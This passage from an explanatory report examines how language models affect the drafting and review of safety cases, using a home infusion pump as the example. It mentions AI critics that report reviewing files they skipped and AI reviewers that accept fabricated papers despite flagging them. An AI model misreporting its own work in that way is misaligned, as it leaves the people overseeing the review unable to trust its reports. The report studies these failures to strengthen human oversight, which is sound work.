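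The rule about required claims could catch this omission if someone had written "address free flow" into the policy, perhaps after reading the FDA's tables for infusion pumps. That would work for a known hazard of a familiar product, but the check would catch only omissions of items on its list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention seven concerns for an infusion pump, including misleading alarms and use under time pressure, though only as an illustration. Comparing the home pump's argument with their list would expose other gaps, but the list doesn't name free flow. Finding a hazard that no list includes takes a different kind of review.

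### Does the checking cost more than the drafting saves?

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, argues that their output is auditable only if an independent reviewer can verify it with far less effort than it took to produce. It says current systems fail this test because verifying their output can take almost as much work as redoing the research, which defeats the purpose of automation.

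There are no such measurements for safety cases. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to measure reviewers' time, among other things, but have no figures yet. The numbers below are invented to show what the answer depends on.

Suppose a language model saves 80 hours of drafting on a safety case with 400 references, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to open each reference and compare it with the claim that cites it. When engineers wrote the case from documents they knew, the reviewer checked a sample of 40, which took 10 hours. If the reviewer has to check all 400 in the machine-written version, that takes 100 hours, and the extra 90 hours exceed the 80 saved in drafting. If software confirms that each reference exists and has the right version number, and this cuts each check to 10 minutes, the full check takes about 67 hours and the sample about 7. The extra checking then takes 60 hours, so the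 company saves 20 hours overall.

The result depends heavily on whether human-written cases need less checking. The reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study found faulty reasoning in all three human-written cases they examined, so a sample of 40 may never have been enough. If every safety case deserves a full check, using a model adds no extra checking work, and the 80 hours are a clear saving. But an engineer who writes from familiar documents has normally opened them, whereas Luna and Sonnet 5 had not opened most of the pages they cited.

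Precise links would reduce the time further, because a reviewer can check "TR-114, page 12, second table" much faster than "TR-114". In a separate experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues had models revise their own reports using either the full sources or only the relevant evidence extracted by the researchers' program. The extracts were a fifth to a tenth as long and improved the reports at least as much. The experiment didn't test people, though, and a passage can mislead without its context. Hirsch and colleagues found that the full document failed to support about 4% to 6% of the passages their systems had copied from it. A reviewer would therefore want to see the exact passage first, with the whole document available.

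The manufacturer saves drafting time, but if its engineers don't check the links between claims and evidence, a regulator's reviewers have to, and they know the files less well. A regulator could move that work back to the manufacturer by declining to start a review until the manufacturer has recorded, for every link, the passage relied on and the name of the engineer who compared it with the claim.

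## Which ways of organising the review catch more errors?

A reviewer can't discover that free flow is missing from the home pump's safety case by tracing its links, so somebody has to think of it. That may be harder after reading a tidy machine-written list of three other hazards. In AI-first review, the person sees the machine's output before forming a judgement, while in human-first review the person judges first. The argument for human-first review comes from an untested mathematical model of safety work and from experiments with doctors, radiologists and members of the public.

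### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI-generated safety analysis narrows the thinking of the engineers who read it, making hazards the AI missed harder for them to find. Siddique's model gives each of four mechanisms a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means no loss.

| Mechanism | How it could affect the pump review | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's three hazards make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
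| Attention allocation | The reviewer spends 70% of the effort checking the AI's entries and 30% looking for new ones | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer thinks of free flow but drops it because the AI did not list it (70% of such findings survive) | 0.7 |
| Time compression | A manager sees the AI finish a draft in minutes and cuts the time for analysis by 40% | 0.6 |

The four values multiply to about 0.10, so this reviewer keeps only a tenth of the ability to find hazards that the AI missed. For one reviewer, Siddique's AI-first formula can be written as:

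share of issues found = A + (1 − A) × s × H

Here A is the share the AI finds, H is the share the person would find alone with enough time, and s is the product of the four values. If A is 65%, H is 85% and s is 0.10, the pair finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68%. The reviewer adds only three percentage points to what the AI finds, and the company gets a worse analysis than its engineer would have produced alone. With no shadow, the same pair would find about 95%.

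All of these numbers are assumptions. Siddique calls the shadow values illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but argues that the conclusions hold for a wide range of values. The formula partly supports this. With the same 65% and 85%, AI-first work does worse than the person alone whenever s is below about 0.67, so a shadow that removes only about a third of the reviewer's ability is enough.

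Skitka's first flight experiment gives a rough idea of a realistic value for s. Students with the computer aid caught 59% of the events it failed to announce, and students without it caught 97%, so s is about 0.61 (59/97). With that value, Siddique's formula would give 83%, slightly worse than the person alone and much better than 68%. Students watching gauges are very different from safety engineers, and nobody cut the students' time, but the comparison suggests that 0.10 may be too pessimistic.

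The formula also does not account for false alarms. It counts the real issues that the AI and the reviewer find, and assumes the reviewer keeps every real issue the AI lists.

### Recomputing the ranking

Siddique derives a break-even point from the formula, which is how good the AI must be for AI-first work to match the person alone:

A ≥ H × (1 − s) / (1 − s × H)

The paper says an AI would have to find 74% of issues before AI-first work stopped doing harm, but its own formula and values give about 84%. An AI that found 74% would bring the AI-first total to only 76%, well short of the 85% needed. The correction strengthens Siddique's warning, because the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

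A second problem weakens the paper's ranking of ways to work. Siddique gives AI-first work 68%. Independent analysis, in which people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges the results, gets 88%. Human-first work, in which the AI looks for gaps in a finished human analysis, gets 90%. But the 88% is for three people, and the other figures are for one. Siddique also applies the 40% cut in time only to the AI-first figure. The table shows the results recalculated for one person in each case.

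| Way of working | Published figure | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI-first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent, then merged | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Human-first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

AI-first work is still the worst option when everyone has enough time. If everyone loses 40% of their time, human-first work falls to about the same level, because it depends on a person who now finds only half of the issues. Siddique expects managers to cut time more when the AI goes first, since they see a draft within minutes. That is plausible, but a manager who knows an AI will check the engineer's work afterwards may also give the engineer less time.

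Small differences in this table mean little. For example, independent analysis gets 84%, one point less than the person alone, although the merged list should include everything the person found. This is because Siddique assumes, only for independent analysis, that 12% of issues lie in blind spots that the people and the AI share. The larger gap between AI-first and independent work is more robust. With three reviewers, AI-first work would reach 73%, still well below 88%.

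### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Researchers have tested human-first work as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these steps originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

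The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). It showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it.

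When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference, with 57% correct against 56%.

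The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept an answer, but it doesn't show that a full human-first judgement works better than a 30-second wait. A wait would probably be less useful in a safety review, because a reviewer can't list a pump's hazards in 30 seconds and may spend the time on something else.

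Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. The human-first group agreed with the AI less often whether the AI was right or wrong.

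On the findings where experts disagree least, the human-first group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Both differences are within the study's margin of error, but if they were exact, human-first work would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. The AI alone scored 94%, so ignoring it usually made a radiologist less accurate.

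Human-first work took no longer on average, although the researchers had expected it to. But once the radiologists had committed to their answers, they revised only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI's flags. A safety reviewer who had already judged the pump's hazard list complete might dismiss an AI's correct warning about free flow just as easily. An organisation could reduce this risk by requiring a written reason for each rejected warning.

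In a more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they gave their own opinion first, and 75% if they had only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

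The AI alone scored nearly 90% in this trial, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so doctors who were influenced by it usually benefited. The result is weak evidence of what happens when the AI is confidently wrong, which is the case that matters for unsupported safety arguments.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI was not independent when it went second, although it had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the answers that doctors pasted in with the case. In a sample of these cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. Human-first review can therefore protect the person's judgement while making the AI's less independent. It would be better to run the AI in a separate session without the reviewer's notes and compare the two results afterwards,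 as in Siddique's independent analysis.

People may also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first reading made by either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, though the AI made more mistakes than the human first readers.

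Forcing functions also have drawbacks. In the meal experiment, people found those designs more complex and tended to prefer designs that left them more exposed to the AI's errors. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

Overall, judging first makes people follow an AI less but doesn't reliably make them more accurate. For most of a safety review, where the AI is checking formats or finding documents, the extra work may not be worthwhile. It is easier to justify for a hazard list or a conclusion about whether evidence is sufficient, because one missed hazard can outweigh many small gains in accuracy. Stein similarly recommends human-first review only for AI findings that significantly affect safety.

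Before opening the safety case, the reviewer would list every way a home infusion pump might hurt someone, then compare that list with the manufacturer's. For the pump, this could take less than an hour. The exercise also works when the manufacturer's engineers wrote the case without AI.

### A beginner's first inspection

The experiment closest to safety document review involved software requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect the requirements for two simple video games. The two documents contained 40 known faults in total, including vague wording, contradictions and inconsistent numbers. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it.

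The students detected faults less accurately with ChatGPT, and it did not save them significant time. They generally did better on their second inspection than on their first, but improved less if they had used ChatGPT for the first one. Broccia and colleagues infer that people who learn to inspect with an AI may develop the skill more slowly.

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and many of the faults were matters of wording. A current model would probably find more of them. But the effect on learning may persist as models improve, since a better assistant leaves the student even less to do. A company could have new reviewers complete their first few inspections alone.

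### Responsibility and practice

Stein recommends that the person who approves an AI-generated finding should be responsible by name for whether it is correct. This has some experimental support. Stein reports that *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. The effect on omission errors is especially useful because neither training nor reminders to verify reduced them in Skitka's experiment with pairs.

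The earlier studies in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some professional pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

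A signature is therefore not enough, as QinetiQ's sign-off of the Nimrod safety case showed. A manager could make reviewers more accountable by asking each one to explain a few approvals to a colleague, with the cited documents open. Reviewers would know in advance that they might be asked, but not which approvals the colleague would choose.

Practice may also help. Stein reports that training in aviation can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that it helps more when pilots experience deliberate failures of the automation than when they only hear that failures are possible. A safety team could adapt this by giving reviewers old safety cases with AI summaries, some of which are wrong, then showing them which errors they missed. Researchers would still have to test whether the lesson carries over to a review that lasts months.

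Stein also wants reviewers to do selected tasks without AI on a regular schedule, so that they keep the skills they need to challenge it. This requires the organisation to keep the original data, older analysis tools and manual procedures available. The exercise also lets managers compare the faults found with and without AI.

These measures will fail if reviewers suffer for using them. Stein warns that schedule pressure or damage to their reputation can discourage reviewers from challenging the AI, whatever the written procedure requires. Stein recommends routinely recording disagreement, including the doubts and alternative explanations the reviewer considered.

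### What acceptance rates can and cannot reveal

Stein's other controls include showing the AI's uncertainty prominently, linking each finding to its source, and monitoring how often reviewers accept or disagree with the AI's findings and how deeply they check them. In *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, NASA similarly tells projects to measure human oversight by how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task.

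A high acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 95% of a tool's findings are right. A perfect reviewer would accept 95% of them, and a reviewer who never checked would accept 100%. If the tool's accuracy then rose to 99%, so would the perfect reviewer's acceptance rate, and a manager looking only at the trend might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that acceptance rates do not distinguish people who rely on the AI from people who had already reached the same conclusion. Some researchers instead measure how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. This requires a record of the first answer, which human-first review provides.

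Even this measure does not show whether the change was a mistake. For example, a reviewer who adds free flow to the hazard list after an AI warning has changed an answer for a good reason. The organisation can only find out whether reviewers catch errors if it already knows about some of the errors in the material they review.

### Planting faults to measure a review

Stein recommends periodic tests in which someone secretly inserts errors, which engineers call seeded errors, and counts how many the reviewers find. The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain.

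Suppose an engineer outside the review team plants 20 faults in a safety case. The reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, and also find nine real faults. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those nine are about 60% of all the real faults. That gives an estimate of 9 / 0.6, or 15 real faults, of which six remain undiscovered.

With only 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 39% to 78%, which corresponds to between 12 and 23 real faults in all. The true uncertainty is larger, because this range ignores the role of chance in finding nine real faults. If the reviewers found 60 out of 100 planted faults, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. An organisation would not want to plant 100 faults in one document, but it could combine the results of several reviews.

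A bigger problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. If the engineer planted only spelling mistakes and broken references, the reviewers might find 60% of those but only 30% of the real faults. The nine real faults they found would then be out of a total of 30, with 21 still undiscovered.

Reporting each kind of fault separately helps. Suppose 12 of the 20 planted faults are bad citations, like the one to TR-097, and the other eight are missing hazards. The reviewers find 11 of the bad citations but only one missing hazard, so the overall rate is still 60%. If eight of the nine real faults they found are bad citations and one is a missing hazard, the estimated totals are about nine bad citations and eight missing hazards. Nearly all of the undiscovered faults would then be missing hazards. One success out of eight is far too little data for a precise estimate, but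 the manager could use it to decide where to look.

The best planted faults are probably copies of mistakes from earlier reviews. An engineer could swap a current test report for an old one, widen a claim beyond its test conditions, or delete a hazard along with every box that mentions it, since a leftover mention would reveal the deletion. Someone else should inspect the altered document, because the person who plants the faults may misjudge how obvious they are. The engineer must keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before anybody uses the safety case to make a decision.

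Another way to estimate the total number of faults is to compare the lists of two reviewers who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer has found 80% of the second reviewer's faults. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all the faults, the total is 12 / 0.8, which is again 15. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a later catch.

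This method fails if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If both had read the same AI summary and all 10 faults on the second list were also on the first, the estimate would fall to 12, and the review would look complete. Bloomfield tried the calculation on two language models' lists of reasons to doubt a safety argument. The estimated total was about 70 for the full lists and 30 for the most important items. Bloomfield calls the figures "not meaningful" but thinks the approach may be useful.

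### What authors learn by writing the case

A good review can still leave a company with nobody who understands why its system is safe. Bloomfield distinguishes two kinds of struggle in writing a safety case. One improves the case by building the author's understanding, while the other only takes effort. Bloomfield advises judging how automation affects the production of documents separately from how it affects the understanding that engineers need.

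An engineer who has to write and defend the claim that the pump's alarm sounds within 30 seconds may ask at which flow rates this is true, and discover that the tests covered only fast ones. That effort is useful, but little is lost if software takes over renumbering the boxes after someone inserts a new goal.

The line between editorial work and core reasoning is not always clear. Bloomfield notes that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". An engineer may find a sentence hard to write because the idea behind it is confused, and a language model would write the sentence without resolving the confusion. In Siddique's model, an AI that only formats and cross-references the work leaves quality almost unchanged, at 84%. If the AI does some of the core reasoning more often, quality falls to about 79% by the paper's formula. These figures are also assumptions.

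AI can also help people understand an argument. When Bloomfield asked language models for reasons to doubt an argument, the dialogue exposed different assumptions about the argument's scope. But Bloomfield also found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace thinking. Bloomfield's talk offers these observations as hypotheses to test. The warning has some indirect support from the experiment by Broccia and colleagues, in which students who started with ChatGPT improved less.

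If the document no longer shows that its author understands the system, a reviewer can question the author directly. It helps to ask for predictions that the reviewer can check. For the pump, the reviewer might ask what would happen if a patient put it on a high shelf, or which claims would need new evidence if the developers changed the alarm software again. The reviewer could also ask which test result would make the author withdraw the claim about the alarm. An engineer who understands the argument should be able to answer without the document or an AI assistant.

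Interviews also have weaknesses. A confident speaker may impress the reviewer as fluent writing does, and a nervous engineer may do badly despite knowing the system well. Comparing the answers with the records would reduce both problems. On a large system, no single author will understand everything, so the reviewer would have to question the people responsible for each part.

### What regulators ask for

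Official guidance already addresses some of this, though much of it was written for other uses of automation. Stein reviews guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It covers how regulators should assess the automation that nuclear companies use, but not how they should manage AI in their own reviews. For example, under the NRC's NUREG-0711, a company should justify what it automates and show that operators can take over if the automation fails. Stein wants regulators to hold their own use of AI to the same standard.

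NASA advises its projects to keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case for the AI and controls on its risks. It also advises them to keep versioned records of their models, prompts and data. This guidance covers AI in NASA's software and decision-making, so it doesn't apply to a manufacturer that uses a chatbot to draft a submission, but the same kinds of records would help a reviewer find out how the draft was produced.

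Requiring companies to show that they understand their own systems may matter more than any rule about AI. Bloomfield points to a British nuclear safety principle, FP4, and describes safety cases as a way to show understanding. On that view, a company that submits a machine-written case still has to show that its own people understand the system. A regulator could question them without first proving that a machine wrote the text.

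A hazard table that engineers worked out themselves can look identical to one they accepted from an AI, so Siddique suggests that independent assessors also ask in what order the people and the AI worked on each part, where each safety claim came from, and, for AI-first work, whether the AI is good enough to avoid making the result worse. A manufacturer that has kept its drafts and logs can answer the first two questions. It can't yet give a sound answer to the third, because that depends on the size of the competence shadow, which nobody has measured.

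## Can a second language model do the checking?

A company that drafts safety cases with one language model may want another model to review them. This would help if the second model were good enough to remove unsupported arguments, but a poor review could itself become another unsupported argument. For example, the home pump's manufacturer could add a fifth circle to its diagram, labelled "Independent AI review: no faults found", and a reader might count it as evidence.

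### Models as reviewers of safety cases

Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on four human-written assurance cases, which covered a pump for pain relief, two vehicle systems and a messaging server. The models applied the four review steps in the GSN standard: understand the argument, check its form, check that it is complete and unambiguous, and look for reasons to doubt it. The researchers turned each step into formal rules for naming an issue, describing it and suggesting a repair. They compared three prompts: a plain request, one that included these rules, and one that added a worked example. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

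No answer key existed, so the researchers could not count how many faults the models found or missed. Instead, two of them agreed on guidelines, and one then scored every review for informativeness, coherence (mainly freedom from invented content) and usefulness, with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst.

| Model | Overall, plain request | Overall, best prompt | Informativeness of doubts* | Usefulness of doubts* |
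|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.20 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

*Scores for the fourth review step, using the prompt with a worked example.

With the plain request, the models often made generic comments. Better prompts fixed much of this, but the last two columns show that the scorer found the models' doubts only moderately useful, even though the models explained them in detail. This matters for hollow arguments because a criticism, like a claim, can be detailed and still have little substance.

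The pump's safety case contained two goals labelled G3. The goal about giving too much medicine had no support, but the goal about giving too little did. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, which was true only of the first. Yu and colleagues attribute the error to the duplicated label. All four models also sometimes overlooked duplicate labels and undeveloped goals, which an ordinary program could find every time.

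The models received only the text of each argument, not the documents it cited, and they wrongly flagged some of those documents as problems. The experiment therefore can't show whether a critic would notice that TR-097, the pump's alarm test, used the wrong software version.

Each of the four models also graded the quality of the cases. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so a good grade from one model does little to predict the grade another would give. These are old models, and current ones would probably write better reviews, but a company would still need an answer key to find out what the models miss.

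### Why two models can miss the same fault

Models that disagree about marks can still miss the same problems. They learn from much of the same public text, so if published arguments about pumps seldom mention high shelves, both models may overlook them. They also usually review the same documents. Without the manufacturer's document register, neither can discover that HF-021, the home-use study, does not exist.

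*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this agreement somewhat, because they offer few wrong answers to choose from.

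At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a company could gain more by pooling what its critics find than by letting them vote. Litvak (2026) tested this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Adding different models caught more errors, but rerunning the same model caught no new ones.

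The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. The home pump's hazard list has the same kind of error, since it leaves out free flow. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors.

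Pooling also creates more reading. The 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and somebody would have to read them all to benefit from the 93 catches. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were false alarms.

### Fake references, formatting and invented results

Two critics may also share a bias toward polished writing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. The paper also reports new tests in which newer models had to choose the better of two answers.

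When an invented citation was added to the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, chose that answer 12 percentage points more often, while the typical 2026 judge chose it 22 points less often. But the typical 2026 judge also chose the better answer 36 points less often when the citation was added to that one. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether this is bias or good sense, because all the citations were fake and some were absurd, such as one that attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. HF-021 looks much more ordinary, and a critic that distrusted every reference would reject the pump's flow test, which is sound, along with HF-021.

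*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) also found that references can mislead models. In seven models, adding a citation, real or invented, raised the rate of hallucination. The effect was strongest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The study tested single claims, not whole documents.

Formatting can affect a model's judgment even when the content is the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth model, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate.

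A different kind of judge may not solve the problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return probabilities instead of written verdicts. The cheaper models were more biased than the 2026 language models on several tests, but the two groups tended to change their verdicts on the same items (a correlation of 0.95). Several of the cheaper models are adapted language models.

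Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, ran an experiment much closer to a hollow safety case. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers about experiments that never took place, then had three other OpenAI models review the papers. The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using real conference decisions. When the papers claimed extraordinary improvements, the reviewers accepted 67% at the stricter threshold and 82% at the looser one. Papers that relied on tidy presentation were accepted less often, at 44% and 59%.

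The reviewer models often flagged a problem with a paper and accepted it anyway. o3, which flagged concerns most often of the three, still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged for integrity, depending on how GPT-5 had fabricated them. A company that read only the scores would miss these warnings. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag, and the same rule would suit safety cases.

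Asking the models directly about fabrication helped little. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, they classified between 45% and 67% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

These models are more than a year old, and the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison. The models also saw only the papers, not the data or laboratory records. Without them, even a stronger model would struggle to distinguish a carefully invented experiment from a real one.

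### Counting the doubts that neither model raised

Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters based on the report of an engineering project called Hardens. Both models produced similar core doubts, such as errors in the software tools, incomplete requirements and human mistakes. Only Gemini's output included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included false confidence created by the tools, so a second model did add something. Neither produced the defeater Bloomfield considered key, although they identified the general class it belonged to. For the home pump, that would be like warning of "too much medicine" without mentioning free flow.

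Bloomfield's estimate of about 70 defeaters comes from the fish-counting method, which multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of items on both. The estimate leaves out doubts about security and about the assurance case itself. The slides give 40 as the number of defeaters behind the estimate, but it is unclear whether each list had 40 or the two lists together had 40 different defeaters. If 40 is the combined number, about 30 defeaters remained unfound. If each list had 40, about 23 were on both, so the lists contained about 57 different defeaters and about 13 remained unfound.

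The estimate also depends on which doubts count as the same. ChatGPT warned in general that a simplified model of the system could hide defects, and Gemini warned about one such model in particular. Counting these as the same doubt increases the number of doubts that appear on both lists, which lowers the estimate.

Bloomfield mainly warns that the lists are not independent, because the two models share training data. Suppose a safety case has 100 faults, and language models can find only 50 of them. Each model finds 40 of those 50, and by chance 32 are on both lists. The method estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 32, or 50 faults. The models have found 48 different faults between them, so only two seem to remain, when the true number is 52. The overlap is large because both models can find only the same 50 faults, but it looks like a sign that they have found nearly everything.

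### What a critic with access to the files can do

One reason to use a language model as a critic is that its mistakes are usually safer than those of a model that supplies evidence. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Viger argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt, which leads to excessive caution, whereas invented evidence creates false confidence.

Eight practitioners tried Viger's method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases, and found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. In a separate assessment of 171 generated defeaters, about 5% could not be repaired. These figures support using a model to suggest doubts, but Viger's argument doesn't cover the doubts the model misses. A reviewer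 who treats a short list as complete will still gain false confidence. A very long list can also do harm, because defeaters can overwhelm a reviewer, as Bloomfield warns.

Access to the sources gives a critic a bigger advantage. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Their own tool, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. In the astrophysics papers, it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no lead in the machine learning papers, where the researchers think the models' training data already covered the literature. A manufacturer's private test reports are more like the astrophysics literature, because they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

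Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. It also combines models from three companies, so retrieval may not explain its whole lead. Other tools also helped. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of numerical errors in astrophysics by reading alone and 91.1% when it could also run code and open files. Most of the systems tested had false-positive rates below 10%.

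A critic like this could compare every link in a 400-reference safety case with its source, and repeat the work whenever an engineer changed a document. Most of the general-purpose models in Litvak's test cost less than 50 US cents per paper. But a critic can skip files and still report that it reviewed everything, so the company should check its log.

A company can also test a machine critic more thoroughly than it can test a human reviewer. Checking copies of old safety cases with hundreds of planted faults would take human reviewers too long, but a model can process the copies overnight. Including unaltered copies would help to measure false alarms, as it did for Zubeldia and colleagues. The company would need to repeat the test when it changed the model or prompt.

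### What a clean review should change

How much a clean report should reassure a reviewer depends on how well the critic finds each type of fault. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that the pump's safety case cites a test of the wrong software version at 10%, and the critic caught 90% of such faults in trials. If the critic raises no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the reviewer puts the chance of a missing hazard at 30%, and the critic caught only 10% of planted omissions, the same report lowers that chance only to about 28%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast fits Litvak's finding that every error that all the systems missed was an omission.

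If two models tend to miss the same faults, a clean report from the second should count for less than a clean report from the first. A clean report from a model that saw only the diagram should hardly change the reviewer's view of the evidence. Even a model that opens every file can't confirm that a test took place if the records are false, and its report isn't evidence that anyone at the company understands the pump.

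If a well-tested critic finds no problems, the home pump's reviewer could reasonably stop comparing most version numbers by hand. The reviewer would do better to spend that time asking what happens when a patient puts the pump on a high shelf.
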